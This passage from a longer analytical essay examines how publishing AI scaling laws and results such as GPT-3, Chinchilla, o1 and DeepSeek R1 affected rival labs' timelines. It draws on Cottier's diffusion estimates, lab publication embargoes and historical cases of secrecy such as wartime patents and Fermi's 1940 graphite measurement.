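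Part of the reason 2020 was different is that OpenAI told developers to change what they were doing, and save compute by building a bigger model and stopping its training earlier. A developer who accepted everything in the Baidu paper would have gone on collecting data and searching for the best network. The shape of the curve can't explain the difference, because Baidu's exponent for language was discouraging and OpenAI's compute law was no more encouraging.

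Another part is that OpenAI showed a model that used its formulas four months after publishing them. Brown and colleagues mention researchers who had argued, also in 2020, that making hardware and data sets ever larger was "not the path forward", because doubling the model size from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG had added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. GPT-3 raised the best score on that test from 68 to 76 percent with no examples, and to 86 percent with a few examples in front of each question. On the best evidence available in early 2020, people could reasonably believe that the gains from scaling were running out, and a fitted curve did not convince them otherwise.

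| Paper | New advice on how to train? | Large model to back it up? | Visible change in other developers' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, December 2017 | No | No | None |
| Komatsuzaki, June 2019 | Yes, about 5 tokens per parameter | No | None traceable to it; ratios did fall after January 2020, but mostly to below 2 |
| OpenAI, January 2020 | Yes, put most extra compute into size | Yes, GPT-3 four months later | Ratios fell from 19 or more to between 0.5 and 2 in most large models |
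| DeepMind, March 2022 | Yes, grow size and data equally | Yes, Chinchilla, in the same paper | Ratios rose to 16 or more |

In these four cases, developers changed their training runs when advice came with a large model that worked, whether or not the advice was right. But four cases are few, and they differ in other ways. OpenAI and DeepMind were famous, while Komatsuzaki was one researcher with one GPU. By 2020 companies also had better tools for training across many chips, so more of them could respond. GPT-3 followed the formulas so quickly that no known rival run falls clearly between the two. Such a run might have shown whether the formulas alone changed what rivals trained.

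## Estimates of how much time GPT-3 gave rivals

The models that rivals trained after GPT-3 show the direction they took, but not when they would have taken it without GPT-3. Ben Cottier tried to estimate the difference in timing in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study for the research organization Rethink Priorities. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling up language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

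Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. He studied nine language models in detail, including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He says that many of his figures could be off by a factor of several in either direction, and that many of his main conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

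He asked whether multiple discovery was involved. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, another part of the study, defines this as two actors independently reaching the same result, probably partly by drawing on the same earlier work. That is close to the middle definition of rediscovery, which allows a group to take its question from others. A model counts as GPT-3-like if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every token, took at least 10²³ operations to train and had enough training data to roughly follow the published scaling laws.

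Epoch AI estimates that Google's chatbot Meena passed the compute threshold in January 2020, but Cottier doesn't count it. With 2.6 billion parameters, Meena would have had to process about seven trillion tokens to use that much compute. Most of those tokens were presumably repeats, so it probably fails the data condition. Google would have met a looser definition four months before the GPT-3 paper.

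### Whether anyone else was about to build GPT-3

Cottier found some evidence that a rival could have been close. OpenAI published its scaling paper four months before the GPT-3 paper, and he thinks that was just enough time for a lab with a model like GPT-2 to act on the formulas. The lab would have needed two months to prepare, one to train the model, and one to test it and write the paper. He concedes that one month is too short for the last step, since Meta took four months after training to publish OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. According to Geoffrey Irving, DeepMind had also begun scaling up language models before the GPT-3 paper.

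Nobody announced a GPT-3-like model until a year after GPT-3, when the South Korean company Naver presented HyperCLOVA. A developer can complete such a project in less than a year, so Cottier infers that the rival projects probably started after GPT-3 came out. He concludes that multiple discovery played no significant part.

He also considered whether a rival had a similar model nearly ready and held it back, because a near copy of GPT-3 would have earned little recognition. He argues that such a rival would probably have done further research and published within six months. Nobody did, so he puts the chance below 50 percent. The argument is weak, because a lab can keep a model secret for longer than that. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper and then said nothing about it for a year. David Luan and Jeff Dean's later accounts of why Google was late are better evidence,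 since neither describes such a model there.

### Eleven months ahead of the trend

Cottier next asked when someone who knew the state of the field just before the GPT-3 paper would have expected a model like it to appear. He made three estimates and averaged them.

For the first, he took Epoch AI's data on the training compute of earlier models, left out GPT-3, and extended the trend until it reached GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations. The answer depends heavily on which models go into the trend.

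| Models in the trend | Growth in compute per year | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | 6.3 times | 17 | 40% |
| Language models, recent large-scale era | 12.6 times | 9 | 20% |
| All fields, whole deep learning era | not given | 33 | 20% |
| Largest models only | 2 times | 22 | 10% |
| All fields, recent large-scale era | 2.5 times | 75 | 10% |

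The weighted average is 25 months, which puts GPT-3's expected arrival in June 2022. The last row has a tenth of the weight but contributes 7.5 of the 25 months. Without it, the average would be 19 months.

These trends predict when an average model will reach a given amount of compute, but GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its time. Cottier therefore made a second estimate. Models with about ten times the trend's compute were common, so he calculated when the language trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 used about 14 times as much compute as the same trend predicted for May 2020, compared with about 11 times for Meena in January and roughly 350 times for Google's translation system in 2016. By this measure, GPT-3 was not a very unusual outlier.

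The third estimate, 12 months, comes from an anonymous researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. Cottier gave the three estimates weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

Cottier's 90 percent interval is 5 to 17 months. He allowed an error of 10 months either way on each estimate, based on the standard deviation of the forecasts in the table, excluding the 75-month one. Averaging the estimates reduces this error to about 6 months if their errors are independent. But the first two estimates use the same data and the same trend, so their errors are not independent, and he says the interval should probably be wider. The interval is also too narrow because it extends only one standard deviation either side of the average, which covers about 68 percent of a normal distribution. Covering 90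 percent takes about 1.64 standard deviations, and that correction alone would widen the interval to about 1 to 21 months.

The result also depends a lot on the weights given to the estimates. It ranges from GPT-3 coming two years early, using only the first, to almost on time, using only the second.

Neither answer is much evidence of who knew the scaling law. The trend reflects what developers were willing to spend, and Cottier thinks GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more. A laboratory could have worked out the formula in 2019 and stayed on the trend line because it lacked the budget.

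### From eleven months to six

Cottier started from his estimate that GPT-3 was 11 months ahead of expectations, although this is different from how much it sped up rivals. He then lowered the figure to 6 months for two reasons. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. The compute trend also does not fully reflect how interested the leading laboratories had become in language models after 2018, when OpenAI and Google released their first well-known ones. He widened the interval to 1 to 18 months because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

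Turc's remark is weaker evidence for a smaller effect than it seems, because a researcher can be unsurprised by a result that her employer had no plans to produce. She also told Cottier that somebody would inevitably have reached GPT-3's scale and that Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI, but she couldn't guess when it would have happened or whether Google would have made it a priority.

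The anonymous researcher said that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Other groups were training bigger language models every few months and getting better results, the researcher said, but not everybody saw that scale was the main ingredient. Cottier treated the researcher's estimate as a forecast of when the field expected GPT-3, gave it a fifth of the weight in the 11 months, and then used the 11 months to estimate the push. The only person who put a length of time on the push therefore had little influence on the final figure, though the estimate was an offhand comment and the researcher added that it was hard to know for sure.

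If GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would have finished training around June 2021 without it, instead of December 2020. The ends of the interval give January 2021 and June 2022, and DeepMind had in fact already published Chinchilla by the later date. The same figure probably doesn't fit Google, which first presented a model of GPT-3's kind in September 2021, 16 months after the GPT-3 paper. Unless Google had finished that model long before, it responded much more slowly than DeepMind, and the two probably didn't gain the same amount of time.

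Cottier's range also leaves almost no room for error in the average wait. If rivals made a discovery at random, once every six months on average, luck alone would spread the wait from about nine days to 18 months in nine cases out of ten. The count of three rediscoveries in 4.3 years gave a much longer average wait of 17 months.

His summary for Rethink Priorities also applies the six-month estimate to the scaling laws. He writes that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. He gives no separate evidence for the claim about scaling laws. His trend data, his interviews and the remark from Irving all concern a very large model, which costs millions of dollars to build, whereas a small team can fit a scaling law in a few weeks. Six months is therefore not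 a good estimate of how much time the January 2020 paper saved anyone.

### What DeepMind and Google lacked

Cottier also found that the two laboratories were held back before GPT-3 because they lacked insight into how useful such models are and how predictable the gains from scale are. They already had enough engineers, data and computing power, and once they knew of GPT-3's success they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

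For developers outside the top few, the main obstacles were compute and then expertise, and knowing the formula didn't remove either. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million (90 percent interval $5 million to $33 million), while Gwern's figure is around $5 million. Cottier puts the total, including experiments and failed attempts, at about $49 million. Meta's copy, made two years later with better chips and more public software, cost about $6 million in total. Cottier thinks publishing GPT-3's training settings saved a developer who wanted to copy the model about 8 percent of the compute.

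If he is right about DeepMind and Google, the scaling paper had not convinced them by May 2020, although it had been public for four months and described how predictable the gains were. Connor Leahy, a researcher who works on large language models, similarly says that before GPT-3 people widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", and he thinks the change was dangerous. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* gives more weight to usefulness. DeepMind's best-known successes had clear targets, such as beating a champion at Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 solved no such problem, and nobody knew beforehand how much training it would take to produce a useful result.

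However, Cottier infers from the order of events and the resources the laboratories already had that they lacked the insight. The same facts fit Luan's account, in which some of Google's researchers had the insight but couldn't gather enough chips to act on it. Luan's interview and Dean's remarks came after Cottier finished his research, so he couldn't consider them.

Cottier also calculates that the allocation rule in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of about three. The paper's own constants give the same factor, but Epoch AI's corrected constants give only about 1.6. Language models' training compute was growing about 6.3 times a year, so a factor of three equals about seven months of growth and a factor of 1.6 about three months. By this rough measure, the paper saved a developer on a fixed budget about as much time as Cottier thinks GPT-3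 saved DeepMind, or about half as much with the corrected constants.

### Rumor, paper or publicity

It's unclear from Irving's remark whether inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement pushed DeepMind, and Cottier couldn't tell either. The difference matters for anyone deciding whether to publish. Withholding the paper would have done little to slow rivals who were reacting to news from friends at OpenAI. If they were reacting to what customers did with the model, withholding the paper wouldn't have slowed them as long as OpenAI still sold access.

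OpenAI posted the paper on May 28, 2020, without a blog post, and Gwern recalls that researchers showed remarkably little interest in it. This was partly deliberate. An OpenAI staff member told Toby Shevlane, co-author of the 2020 paper on offense and defense in science, that the company had thought it responsible to release "a really big, dull paper". In June, OpenAI announced a service that let outside developers send text to the model and get its answers. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak until July 11, then peaked in the week of July 19. Twitter posts about it rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around July 20. The most popular ones showed the model writing code.

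The general public therefore reacted to the demonstrations, not the paper, but a research manager at DeepMind may well have read the paper in May. Gopher's training began in November, so DeepMind had time to respond to either.

### The four-month and nine-month delays

OpenAI also chose when rivals could learn of GPT-3. The same staff member told Shevlane that the model existed long before the paper came out, and that the company delayed publication because of worries about artificial general intelligence. The staff member did not think a few months mattered much and described the wait as tense, because "it's really costly if someone releases their paper" first.

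Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019. He allows three months for testing the model and writing the paper, so the paper would have been ready in January 2020, four months before OpenAI released it. If the October date is right, OpenAI published its scaling formulas after it had trained GPT-3, the kind of model they justified building. It would also have needed at least a rough version of the formulas by the summer of 2019, which would support its claim to have worked independently of the MIT group.

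The same method gives nine months for Gopher. This figure is firmer because DeepMind reported the training dates. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and parameters to limit the spread of things that could do harm without further alignment work. Cottier supposes that the same concern delayed the paper. An employee of another industry lab told him offhand that Google had probably delayed PaLM by a couple of months too.

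Cottier thinks both long delays slowed rivals significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. A four-month delay can't have set a rival back more than four months, and it set them back less if news leaked.

In hindsight, OpenAI's fear of being beaten looks exaggerated, since Naver's announcement came a year after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thinks it plausible that OpenAI published earlier than it needed to, but says he lacks the evidence to be confident.

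## Cases where results were withheld

OpenAI and DeepMind delayed their papers on GPT-3 and Gopher, so rivals learned the results and the methods at the same time. More recently, laboratories have often announced what a system can do without saying how they built it. Rivals' reactions to these announcements show how much of a paper's value lies in its method and how much in the news that something works.

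### What the o1 announcement gave away

In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earn a reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US exam for top high school mathematics students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved about a tenth.

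The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on this exam. One showed accuracy rising smoothly with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising smoothly with the compute the model used while answering. Both compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. A rival could therefore learn that accuracy rose predictably with compute, but not how much compute a given improvement would take.

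OpenAI did not disclose how to divide compute for a model like o1 among ordinary training on text, reinforcement learning and answering. It said only that the limits on scaling o1's approach "differ substantially" from those on ordinary training. It also showed users a summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the original, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test for AI systems, inferred that OpenAI was training on large numbers of machine-written chains of thought, but could not tell how the company selected them.

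OpenAI's announcement of o1 made the model's usefulness public, since it came with test scores and a preview that customers could try. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* quotes OpenAI's lead of applied research, who compared the release to GPT-3's because people would find valuable uses that the company couldn't predict.

Snell, Lee and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind had already published part of this in August 2024, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They had a model either revise its answer repeatedly or write many answers for a second network to choose from, depending on the difficulty of the question. Matching the approach to the question needed up to about four times less compute than always choosing the best of many answers. On questions that the model had some chance of solving, extra compute at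 answering time could help more than using a model about 14 times larger. Thus, a month earlier, the paper had made public the sort of allocation result that OpenAI withheld, but it did not show that large-scale reinforcement learning could teach a model to use the extra time far better.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot four months later

On January 20, 2025, a little over four months after the o1 announcement, two Chinese companies presented comparable models: DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek had already shown a preview in November, about ten weeks after o1. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, this preview beat OpenAI's preview of o1 on the AIME, 52.5 percent to 44.6 percent.

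The companies reported the scores below themselves, for a single attempt at each question. R1-Zero is an experimental version of R1. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU is the set of exam questions DeepMind had used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
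| GPQA, hardest set | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took an ordinary language model, V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training it on worked solutions written by people. At each step they gave the model 32 questions with checkable answers, and it made 16 attempts at each. A simple program rewarded correct answers and the right format. The researchers then compared every attempt with the others at the same question:

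$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, counting only the reward for correctness. Training then makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's AIME score had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of R1's training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

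By withholding its method, OpenAI delayed DeepSeek by less than four months, since DeepSeek would have needed some of that time to build and train R1 even with full instructions. DeepSeek did lose some time on two techniques that outsiders had suspected OpenAI of using. The first version of its paper describes failed attempts to reward individual steps of reasoning and to search systematically through possible solutions.

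### Whether DeepSeek found the method independently

Shortly after R1's release, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed the company had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had little reason to flatter a competitor, though his remark also reminded readers that OpenAI had found them first. He was judging from a paper and could not know what DeepSeek's researchers had heard or guessed about o1. His claim has some support, because DeepSeek published the comparison method it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

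DeepSeek's work probably counts as rediscovery under the middle definition, which lets a group borrow its question. It doesn't meet the strict definition, because DeepSeek's researchers knew that o1 existed, that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning and that more compute helped. In Norbert Wiener's view, that knowledge would have put them halfway to the answer.

In January 2025 the press also reported that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this denial was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but he said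 other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggest it works without such examples.

OpenAI hid o1's original chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them, which is also evidence against wholesale copying. DeepSeek's paper does acknowledge that some of the web pages in its base model's training data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. The company says it did not include these answers on purpose. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that reinforcement learning needs a model that already guesses the right answer now and then, and that text from a stronger model could have made V3-Base a better guesser.

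The copying dispute is mainly about where the base model's ability came from. Even if OpenAI's suspicion was justified, DeepSeek had to discover how to turn that ability into long, accurate reasoning.

### Why nobody did it sooner

The anonymous forum post *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3* calls the idea behind o1 obvious. People had been discussing reinforcement learning on chains of thought in 2022 and 2023, and the post asks why no competitor tried it at a decent scale.

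The models of 2022 may have been too weak. If all 16 of a model's attempts at a question are wrong, they all earn the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving each question would fail all 16 attempts on about 85 percent of questions, while one with a 15.6 percent chance would fail them all on only about 7 percent. If this explanation is right, several companies had strong enough models at about the same time because their base models had improved at about the same rate, and R1 might have appeared in early 2025 even if OpenAI had never announced o1.

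The other explanation is that rivals doubted the idea was worth a large investment. Reuters had reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project in November 2023, and again in July 2024, when it gave the code name Strawberry. No competitor released a comparable system in the ten months between the first report and OpenAI's announcement. Within about four months of the announcement, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Google had all presented reasoning models. Rivals evidently responded less to rumors than to a working model with published scores, as had happened with GPT-3.

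The two explanations are compatible, and the dates alone can't show which mattered more. Google and DeepSeek both published relevant work in the first eight months of 2024, so both had their own research to build on.

According to an unconfirmed second-hand account, OpenAI's staff believed before the release that other leading companies had already worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind, and the release helped them more than OpenAI expected. If this is true, the staff made the same mistake as David Luan, who had thought before GPT-3 that Google would finish first. A laboratory's belief that a competitor is about to publish is therefore a poor reason to publish first.

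### Publishing the method as well

DeepSeek published its method and R1's parameters, though not its training data, and many more groups responded than after o1. Fortune (2025) reports that by early February 2025 open projects were trying to reproduce R1, and that Tunstall hoped they could together "decipher the secrets of R1". By September, Sun thought that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

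After the o1 announcement, the companies that caught up quickly already had strong models, many chips and experienced staff. Universities and small groups could join in after R1. Withholding the method therefore held back these weaker competitors more than the rivals OpenAI was most worried about. The comparison is imperfect because R1's parameters were also free for anyone to build on, and by then two companies had shown that the approach worked.

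### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Rivals had matched o1 by January 2025, but a public formula for OpenAI's training curve took much longer. In October 2025, 13 months after OpenAI announced o1, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reported that reinforcement learning still had no predictive method comparable to the scaling laws for ordinary training. The paper's experiments, done mostly at Meta, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

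They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves and fitted this formula to it:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_0 is the starting score, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. If B is 1, a run with four times C_mid achieves 80 percent of the possible gain and one with nine times C_mid achieves 90 percent. This curve flattens as the score nears A, whereas a power law without a floor predicts steady improvement for as long as a developer keeps adding compute.

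Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000 GPU-hours. That forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that the fits were steadier when they left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours. The MIT group had similarly found that runs close to random guessing were useless for forecasting.

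The choice of method matters more in reinforcement learning than it did in the older scaling studies. At Baidu, language models of different designs had improved at nearly the same rate, so a ranking made on small data sets could be trusted. In reinforcement learning, some methods that look better at small budgets end up worse at large ones, a crossing of curves that the Bell Labs group had warned about in 1993. The number format also matters. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the output layer with 32-bit precision, a fix they took from a 2025 paper by the Chinese company MiniMax, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A laboratory that had seen only OpenAI's smooth curve could have built a system that leveled off too early, with no way to tell whether the idea or its own numerical precision was at fault.

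Their formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, so it can't be used to work out how to divide compute between ordinary training and reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the compute for its base model, and that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. These figures reflect developers' choices, which may be far from the best split.

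In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to recover some of the missing information from OpenAI's charts. By his rough estimate, a gain that takes ten times the compute at answering time takes about a hundred times the compute in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI recovered DeepMind's measurements from a figure in a similar way, but Ord had far less to work with.

None of this research independently rediscovered the idea that such laws exist. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, cites OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and Moonshot's report on Kimi k1.5. Companies such as OpenAI presumably have better curves of their own. If so, the 13 months measure how long outsiders went without a published law, and the companies' private knowledge may have been spreading during that time.

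### Stricter rules on publishing

Laboratories were already publishing less by the time OpenAI announced o1. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety, but said it could forecast the model's loss accurately. Rivals could therefore learn from the report that scaling was still predictable, but not how OpenAI had allocated its compute.

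Noam Shazeer said in his interview with Patel, recorded around the end of 2024, that Google, too, publishes "a little less" these days. Jeff Dean said that Google may publish a technique at once, put it into a product first and describe it later in more or less detail, or never publish it if it is "super critical".

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Strategic papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers needed several colleagues to approve publication. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added a further review for papers from FAIR, its long-established research lab.

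These rules show that managers think some papers help competitors, but not that the managers are right, because a company loses little by delaying a paper and may overrate its own results. OpenAI apparently overrated its results when it feared that somebody would publish before GPT-3. Competition is only one motive for withholding results. According to the Financial Times, researchers at Google DeepMind complained that the company was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad.

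The length of the embargo is more informative, because it suggests that Google expects rivals to need months to find a strategic result themselves. If it expected them to need years, six months would protect very little of its lead, and if it expected them to need only weeks, an embargo would do little. Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind six months, and rivals took four months to match o1. This is weak evidence, since an embargo is also a compromise with researchers who want credit for their work.

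If laboratories withhold the results they value most, the papers they still publish will tend to be the ones that help rivals least, so a study of recent papers would underestimate the effect of publishing a typical discovery.

### Secret patents and early disclosure

Economists have measured the effects of secrecy across thousands of inventions, which nobody can do for scaling laws. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret and not to apply abroad, and it stopped examining the applications. Most of the orders covered advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended.

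In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that companies moved their patenting away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. The shift lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after most orders had ended. Secrecy also hindered the sale of products based on the inventions and slowed follow-on invention by others, though it does seem to have kept the technology out of public view.

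Only some of Gross's findings on wartime secrecy orders carry over to scaling laws. The companies probably left the affected fields because the government could stop them from profiting from their inventions, whereas OpenAI could freely use a formula it withheld. The slower follow-on work is the relevant finding, because the people doing it could not read about the inventions. But a wartime order could conceal a whole line of engineering, while a rival can measure a scaling law in its own experiments. Gross's result is therefore a better guide to the effect of withholding training methods, which have many small details, than to the effect of withholding the knowledge that loss falls along a curve.

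By contrast, the US patent office's switch to publishing applications 18 months after filing, under a law passed in 1999, made the typical invention public about two years earlier. Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu studied the effects in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023) by comparing American patents with European patents on the same inventions. The European patents had always appeared after 18 months, and anything affecting an invention's general popularity would affect both.

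After the change, later patents cited American patents more often and sooner. Patents on nearly identical inventions overlapped less, those on more distantly related inventions overlapped more, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. This suggests that companies wasted less effort duplicating each other's research, which agrees with the fall in conflicting applications that Clancy reports. Companies in fields with longer delays before a patent was granted had more to gain from early disclosure, and they raised their research spending by about 4 percent for each standard deviation of extra delay.

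This evidence suggests that earlier publication speeds up other people's work, even when the information would have come out anyway. That counts against the claim that a paper has no effect if rivals would soon learn its contents. The size of the effect may differ for scaling laws. The change brought disclosure forward by two years, much longer than the delays of four to twelve months for GPT-3 and Gopher. The 4 percent is also an average over many ordinary inventions, while scaling laws affected how companies spent unusually large sums.

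A patent also lets a company disclose an invention and still charge rivals for using it, but rivals can use OpenAI's published scaling laws immediately and without paying. A laboratory therefore loses more by publishing a scaling law than a company does by disclosing a patented invention.

### The graphite measurement of 1940

Physicists faced a similar decision before building the first nuclear reactor. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many neutrons. Even a good design with very pure graphite can sustain a chain reaction by a margin of only a few percent.

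In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured neutron absorption in graphite at Columbia University and found it low enough for graphite to be used in a reactor. Their colleague Leo Szilard, who had been urging physicists to keep such results from Germany, asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi thought this was absurd, but George Pegram, the head of the physics department, sided with Szilard, and the measurement stayed secret.

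Early in 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same measurement in Heidelberg and got a value about twice as high, probably because of impurities in their graphite or nitrogen from the air. At that value, a reactor using graphite and natural uranium would not work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that saboteurs and bombers later attacked. Fermi's graphite reactor started up in Chicago in December 1942, while Germany never achieved a chain reaction.

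According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Pegram's decision was crucial because the Germans would have seen that Bothe's number was wrong if Fermi had published. The historian Mark Walker and others dispute this. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had told the army office that ran the project that impurities such as boron could explain Bothe's result. These historians say the officials knew that pure enough graphite might work and chose heavy water because purifying graphite seemed too expensive.

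Walker's account weakens the case for a large effect but doesn't rule one out. A published American measurement would have been much stronger evidence than a colleague's suspicion, and it might have changed the officials' view of whether purification was worth the price. But they would still have faced that price, and the project also had a small budget and little urgency. Nobody can say how many months the secrecy delayed the German project, or whether it delayed it at all.

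The measurement is more like the allocation rule than the power law. In both cases, any well-equipped group could try to measure the answer, but a small experimental fault gave a wrong one that looked reasonable. A correct number most helps a rival that has already found a wrong one and stopped looking. DeepMind's correction helped other developers in this way in 2022, when most of them were training on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

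Bothe's error stayed inside a secret program, where few people could check it, while OpenAI published its mistaken advice, so DeepMind could test it. If OpenAI had kept its formulas secret, rivals would have avoided the error, but OpenAI might have kept making it longer.
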